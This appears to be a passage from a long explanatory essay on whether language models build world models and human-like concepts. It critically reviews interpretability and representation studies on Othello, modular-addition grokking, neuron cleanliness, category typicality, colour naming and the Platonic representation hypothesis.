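The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

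To find out whether the network kept track of the board, researchers used probes. A probe is a small program, trained separately, that tries to read one fact from a network's internal activity. The activity at any point in the network is a long list of numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

w · x + b.

If the total is positive, the probe outputs yes. Researchers choose w and b using positions where they know the answer, then test the probe on new positions.

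Linear probes for "black" and "white" had failed. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg instead trained probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these recovered nearly every square. When they edited the network's activity to change a disc's owner or empty a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using this information to predict moves. The information also meets the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed, because no linear function could compute the colours directly from the list of moves.

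Later evidence suggested that the network used a long list of special cases to calculate its accurate summary of the board. A 2024 analysis found a "bag of heuristics", with many rules that each apply to one part of the board. One rule worked only when somebody had just played on A4 and the neighbouring squares were in a particular state. A person needs only one rule to work out which discs change colour anywhere on the board. The network also had features that tracked how far the game had progressed and favoured moves common at that stage, such as edge squares late in the game.

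Vafa and colleagues also applied their two measures to Othello. Their transformer's first choice was legal more than 99% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. It was especially likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same next moves. When they trained another type of network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. We might expect this from training that rewards only predictions of moves.

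For Othello, the low scores are weak evidence that the network lacked a useful model of the board. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored about the same as the trained network for respecting states and higher for distinguishing them (0.84). But when both networks learned to judge which colour had more discs, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Vafa and colleagues report a correlation between a combination of their two scores and performance on such tasks, but they omit its sign, which is negative by their own figures.

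In an earlier study that doesn't depend on these scores, Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers in 2024 on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always gave legal turns, but the map implied by their directions contained streets that couldn't exist, and detours often made them fail. Drivers who have learned many routes but lack an accurate map may likewise not know how to get round a closed road. The newer tests measure what a network learns from further training instead of how it performs one fixed task.

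### A sum on a circle

Arithmetic provides the clearest case of a network replacing stored answers with a rule. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. A table of the answers to all 12,769 possible sums takes about 87,000 bits, far more than the rule takes.

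Researchers trained the network on only some of the sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as we would expect if it had memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed and sudden generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treated numbers as angles, as Beckmann and Queloz explain. The number 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn, or 175.2 degrees, and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. The two angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leaves the direction unchanged.

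It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

To choose an answer, the network subtracts each possible answer's angle from the combined angle and takes the cosine of the difference. For 13 the difference is zero, so the score is 1, the highest possible. But 12 and 14 both score 0.998, which is too close to 1 for the choice to be reliable.

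The network solves this by doing the same calculation on several circles, on which each number turns the angle further, and adding the scores. Suppose it uses five circles on which the angles are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. The scores for four possible answers are then:

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
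| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

On the first circle, 21 is almost as good as 13, but the second rules it out. No wrong answer has a total above 2.59.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different points in training. They found that the circuit for adding angles formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2024 study by DeMoss and colleagues in which the complexity of such networks rose, then fell just as the networks began to generalise.

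This is good evidence that a network can come to understand a small subject by compressing it. But the networks made the change only when the researchers used weight decay. Weight decay involves no knowledge of arithmetic, so it is a much weaker kind of help than choosing a window of two positions for the planets. Still, the conditions were unusual, because the network saw the same few thousand sums repeatedly, whereas a language model sees most of its training text only once.

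### Several methods at once

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to distinguish three grades of understanding in language models:

1. **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions.
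2. **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also includes keeping track of a changing situation, as the Othello network does.
3. **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule or procedure, as in modular addition.

The third grade is closest to what Wilkenfeld and Chaitin mean by understanding, because one short procedure replaces a long list. A model could have much of the first two grades without the third.

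Large language models contain general procedures. One of the simplest completes a repeated pattern. When "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, one part of the model marks "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another part finds the mark and raises the probability of "Jordan". This works just as well for random strings of tokens, so the model can't be relying on facts about Michael Jordan.

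Language models usually combine several methods to produce one answer. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while another computes that it ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A third mechanism computes the last two digits. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

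These methods can also conflict. The statements "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" imply that some apples are institutions, as long as there are any apples. Language models are less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about apples and fruit. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can override it and lead the model to the wrong answer.

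Beckmann and Queloz think this makes machine understanding very different from ours. Since a language model doesn't share people's limited memory, they suggest that it could understand something without relying on a small number of principles. This conflicts somewhat with the view that understanding is compression, but less than it might seem, because estimating a sum and finding its last digit are both short procedures that also work on sums the model has never seen. A model that combines them is still doing something very different from looking up answers.

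Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a higher standard by describing intelligence as doing "more with less", as when physicists reuse the inverse square law for gravity, light and sound. They argue that language models had at best shown that they could do "more with more", by adding new capabilities without a small set of ideas to connect them. They point out that a calculator is also very capable, but nothing in it allows one method to lead to another. Better test scores alone can't refute their argument, because a model could reach the same score either way.

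### Fractured or clean

Two networks can behave identically but work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site then made random changes to the networks that generated them. No one had set out to make a skull. The researchers gave the second network the same layout with random starting weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the finished skull picture.

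In the bred network, the two sides of the skull come mostly from the same calculation. Changing a single weight might open or close the mouth, or make one eye wink, and the result still looks like a skull. In the trained network, the two halves don't become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

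The two networks give the same colour for every point, but the bred one would be much easier to adapt to draw a different face. This bears on whether, of two people who give the same answers, the one with the shorter description in her head understands more. A defender of the compression view could say that the shorter description adds this adaptability, though it would matter less to someone who will never have to learn anything new.

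However, the comparison is biased towards the bred network. People on Picbreeder chose from random variations of pictures, so networks whose variations looked sensible were more likely to survive. The bred network was therefore likely to do well when the researchers varied its weights again. Both networks are also tiny, and each learned only one picture.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from a language model, GPT-3. When they said they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things that made, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two sums. It might instead have used the same procedure for both, with the animal names causing the error. Newer models also don't make such simple mistakes. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model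 can stop making visible mistakes while remaining just as fractured inside.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, are understandable in current models. Many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, when positive and negative activity are counted separately.

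Cammarata also describes how a neuron can acquire jobs that look unrelated. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that what neurons do is predictable and easy to describe briefly. In related work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

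If a model needed only a few neurons for each token, that would also suggest it works compactly. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the specialised parts of one model that handled it, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token if their loss was allowed to rise by the same amount. Larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The larger models also predict text better, so the extra neurons may account for more of what is in the text.

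Cammarata's findings are evidence against the claim that language models are badly entangled, but they provide much less evidence about whether the models are fractured. A model could have one set of neurons that only adds pencils and another that only adds geese. Every neuron would then have a single clear function, but the model would have learned addition twice. Researchers could test for this by switching off the neurons that a model uses to add pencils and checking whether it can still add geese.

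## Whether language models and people form the same concepts

No formula defines "bird" or "furniture" the way one describes gravity, so researchers study everyday concepts in language models by comparing them with people's. If models and people both compress what they learn about the same world, we might expect them to group things in similar ways. That expectation is weak, though, because very different groupings can be equally efficient, as with colour vocabularies.

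### Robins and penguins

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate how typical various items were of a category. A robin, for instance, is a very typical bird. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected the ratings from three of these studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 language models.

They represented each item by its starting embedding, and also by the model's internal activity at each layer as it processed a short sentence containing the word. They then applied k-means to sort the items into as many groups as people use. This method picks a set of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps.

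Adjusted mutual information measures how closely these groups match the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.45 with their starting embeddings and 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, which has only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to the best layers of modern models. Broad categories therefore seem easy to recover from which words appear near each other. The exact level of agreement is less certain, because the paper's appendix lists the starting embeddings' scores for individual models on each study, and none is above 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45.

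The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name (for example, whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was) and compared the results with people's ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, they were about 0.15 in all three studies, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec. The researchers conclude that language models learn the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

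The test shows only that the embeddings don't arrange birds as people do, so it may underestimate how well the models represent typicality. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't particularly require it to place "robin" close to "bird" in its first layer, because later layers can compute the connection. The model might still answer correctly if asked directly which of two birds is more typical.

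### Eight animals in two groups

Shani and colleagues also asked whether people or models compress more efficiently. They scored each way of grouping the items by

complexity + β · spread,

where lower is better and β, which they set to 1, determines how much the spread counts. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. Picking out one of eight items takes 3 bits. If they are in two groups of four, someone who knows the group needs only 2 more bits, so the complexity is

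log₂ 8 − (4 log₂ 4 + 4 log₂ 4) / 8 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

The complexity depends only on the sizes of the groups, so two random groups of four would have the same complexity as a group of four birds and a group of four fish. The spread distinguishes sensible groups from random ones. It is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group.

Suppose a model's embeddings place eight animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, eagle at 2, penguin at 6, cod at 7, salmon at 8, trout at 9 and tuna at 10. The penguin is near the fish because texts about penguins often mention the sea. Four possible groupings score as follows:

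| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | Score | Score with all positions halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 12.98 | 12.98 | 3.25 |
| Birds and fish | 1 | 3.22 | 4.22 | 1.80 |
| Penguin with the fish | 0.95 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 1.33 |
| Each animal alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

By this score, someone who puts the penguin with the birds compresses less efficiently than someone who puts it with the fish. Using real embeddings, Shani and colleagues likewise found that the models' groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups they tried. They infer that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more nuance and allow more flexible reasoning.

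The inference doesn't follow, because the researchers measured the spread in the models' own embeddings. K-means looks for the groups with the smallest spread in that same space, so the human categories had little chance of having a smaller one. A library that shelves its books by subject takes up more shelf space than one that shelves them by height, but this doesn't show that its librarians are worse at organising. A fairer test would also place the items according to people's judgements of similarity and compare the two sets of groups there, where the human categories would presumably do much better.

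The score also depends partly on the scale of a model's embeddings, because it adds bits to squared distances. Halving all the positions leaves the same animals close together and doesn't change the complexity, but it cuts the spread to a quarter. In the table, this changes "birds and fish" from worse than no grouping to clearly better.

The score also doesn't account for how people use categories. Someone who learns that a penguin is a bird can guess that it has feathers and lays eggs, and can convey this to a listener with the word "bird", but neither ability improves the score. Shani and colleagues also did not find that models with worse scores were more capable. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and results on the MMLU exam questions was −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are a proxy and "one lens among many".

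Shani and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with evidence that human colour vocabularies are close to the limit of efficiency. The colour studies measure communication, and they take the distances between colours from human perception. People's categories can be nearly efficient when measured with human distances but inefficient when measured with a model's. Earlier work by Zaslavsky and others also found near-efficient naming for household objects, which are closer than colours to the items Shani and colleagues used.

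Shani and colleagues also examined 57 versions of the open model OLMo-7B from different points in its training. The model had reached most of its agreement with human categories by step 100,000 of 557,000. After that, the layer that best matched human categories moved from the 29th to the 23rd, which the researchers interpret as the model reorganising towards more efficient codes. This resembles the late compression that Conklin and colleagues measured in a related model, though the two groups define compression differently.

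### Passing on colour names

Colours allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give models and people the same task and score both by human perception. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) suggested that the trade-off between complexity and accuracy could also guide the design of machines' categories. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked whether language models follow this trade-off without being trained to.

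The researchers had 39 models name the survey's 330 colour chips, choosing from a list of English colour words. The models received each colour as the three numbers a screen uses to display it, and those that could process images also received it as a coloured square. Many models used simpler colour vocabularies than English speakers, even after training on huge amounts of English. Larger models with further training to follow instructions came closer to English speakers' naming, and Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 came closest. In one model whose training the researchers followed, most of the improvement came from that further training and very little from next-word prediction.

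A model could match English colour naming just by repeating patterns in English text. To look for a bias of the models' own, Imel and Zaslavsky copied an experiment in which people had passed on invented colour words. They assigned made-up words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu" to the chips at random, showed a model a sample of these pairs, and had it name all 330 chips. They then gave a sample of its answers to a fresh copy of the model, and so on.

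After about four generations, the vocabularies were close to the limit of efficiency and had become more like real languages. Gemini's vocabularies ended up covering the same range of complexity as human languages, while those of Gemma, Llama and Qwen stayed at the simple end. When the experiment began with 14 words, most of the models moved to simple vocabularies almost at once. Carlsson and colleagues had seen small networks oversimplify similarly when they only learned from one another and never had to communicate. Gemini avoided this without having to communicate, perhaps because it was better at learning from dozens of examples in a prompt.

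Imel and Zaslavsky take this as evidence that the models share a human preference for efficient categories. The prompts never mentioned colour and called the three numbers "features". But many web pages list such numbers beside colour names, so a model trained on those pages might still recognise them, and two other results suggest that this happened. When the researchers described colours by coordinates designed to match human perception, every model became worse at naming them in English, even though those coordinates place similar colours closer together. And when they described circles by size and by the angle of a line inside, Gemini did poorly until they gave it pictures. They explain that online text probably doesn't connect those numbers with anything visible. Such text does exist for colours, so the models may have learned human categories from it.

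*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that process pictures agree with people on the names of the most typical colours but diverge on others. The models used 21 common terms, compared with the 11 basic ones found in studies of people, and sometimes gave the same colour different names on different objects. Changing the language part of a model changed its colour names, which is further evidence that some of these categories come from text.

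### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A bolder proposal is that all sufficiently capable models are moving towards the same concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Pictures and text, like those shadows, both reflect the same world, so models trained on either should come to represent that world.

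To test this, the researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model converted each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures with the closest numbers and the ten captions closest to its own, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those ten pictures. The score is the average share that matched. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, since each set of ten comes from 1,023 others.

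The highest scores were about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement. They considered the trend more important. Language models that needed fewer bits to encode text agreed more with vision models, and among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also agreed more with each other.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. The third reason is a version of the claim that compression leads to understanding, because it relies on the assumption that the simplest account of the data also describes the world.

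They also prove a result for an idealised world. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 4%. By chance, both would appear in only 1%, so they occur together four times as often as expected. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 2 bits. Certain learners, trained to tell which observations go together, represent things so that the similarity of any two equals this logarithm, apart from a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, the logarithm is the same for pictures and text, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on text end up with the same similarities.

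Real pictures and descriptions don't match up this way. One photograph can have many captions, and Huh and colleagues admit that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds of data share some structure but calls the Platonic view unmotivated. It points out that assuming a perfect match makes the statistics identical in every medium. The proof therefore assumes much of the agreement it is meant to explain.

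### Wider networks and larger collections

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when two networks have nothing in common. Larger networks typically represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more accidental similarity. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

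To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and calculated how much similarity appeared anyway. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ranking such standards of agreement by strength. Huh and colleagues claim agreement by the strongest standard, but their evidence meets one near the weakest.

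Even the nearest neighbours found by vision and language models overlap less in a larger collection. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a red sports car may be the only other car, so both models find it. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave*, using ten neighbours for every collection size. The agreement score was 0.135 with 1,024 pictures and captions but only 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

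A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates they had failed to remove. When they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but different arrangements within them. One of their own results complicates this conclusion. With detailed captions, agreement about the order of pictures within a category reached 77% to 85% of the level between two vision models, compared with 51% to 58% for the order of all the pictures together.

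Whether agreement rises with capability is also disputed. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer followed this trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replaced the short, messy Wikipedia captions with careful descriptions, and the trend returned. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated with MMLU scores at 0.66, and at 0.59 after the researchers cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. It did not reliably correlate with mathematics scores. The best pairs now scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But this study again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so it measured agreement only about broad categories.

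These scores describe how models arrange things, which may not affect what the models do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this by finding, for each word, the change in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The changes found in different models mostly matched after a single rotation. The researchers then took the change for a word in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a second model's internal activity for one region of a picture. The second model named a different object there. This is stronger evidence than matching neighbours, although the second model had already learned to connect pictures with words.

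### A shared world or shared data

Models might form similar representations because they describe the same world or because they learned from the same material. For two language models, the second explanation is hard to rule out, since developers train most of them on overlapping parts of the web. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks. Some experiments varied how many training examples the two networks shared. In others, both networks saw the same images of shapes and digits, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. Sharing more examples or more of the task made the networks' representations more similar, and sharing both had the largest effect.

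Similar designs can also make networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 problems, using a measure on which 1 means the same arrangement. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the reverse was true. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure gives inflated scores, and the sets of problems that most models got right or wrong had only about 200 problems each, so the exact scores mean little. But models that were converging on reality should be most alike on the problems they get right, and outside mathematics these models were not.

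Agreement between a vision model trained without captions and a language model trained without pictures is better evidence of a shared world, because the two share no training data. For example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by how language models trained on text represent them. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours.

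Still, people produced both kinds of data. They photograph the things they write about, and they build cameras that record light in three bands chosen to suit human eyes. So the world that the two models share may be the part that interests people, as people see it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a similar, more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on what the models are converging to, and that similarity depends on the data used to compare the models as well as on the models themselves.

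Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either. Two of Krestnikov's small networks, trained on the same consistent false rule of algebra, would presumably represent it in much the same way. To test whether vision and language models agree because of the world itself or because of what people choose to photograph, researchers could train vision models on pictures nobody chose to take, such as footage from cameras left at random places, and compare them with the same language models. If the agreement fell sharply, much of it must have come from those choices.
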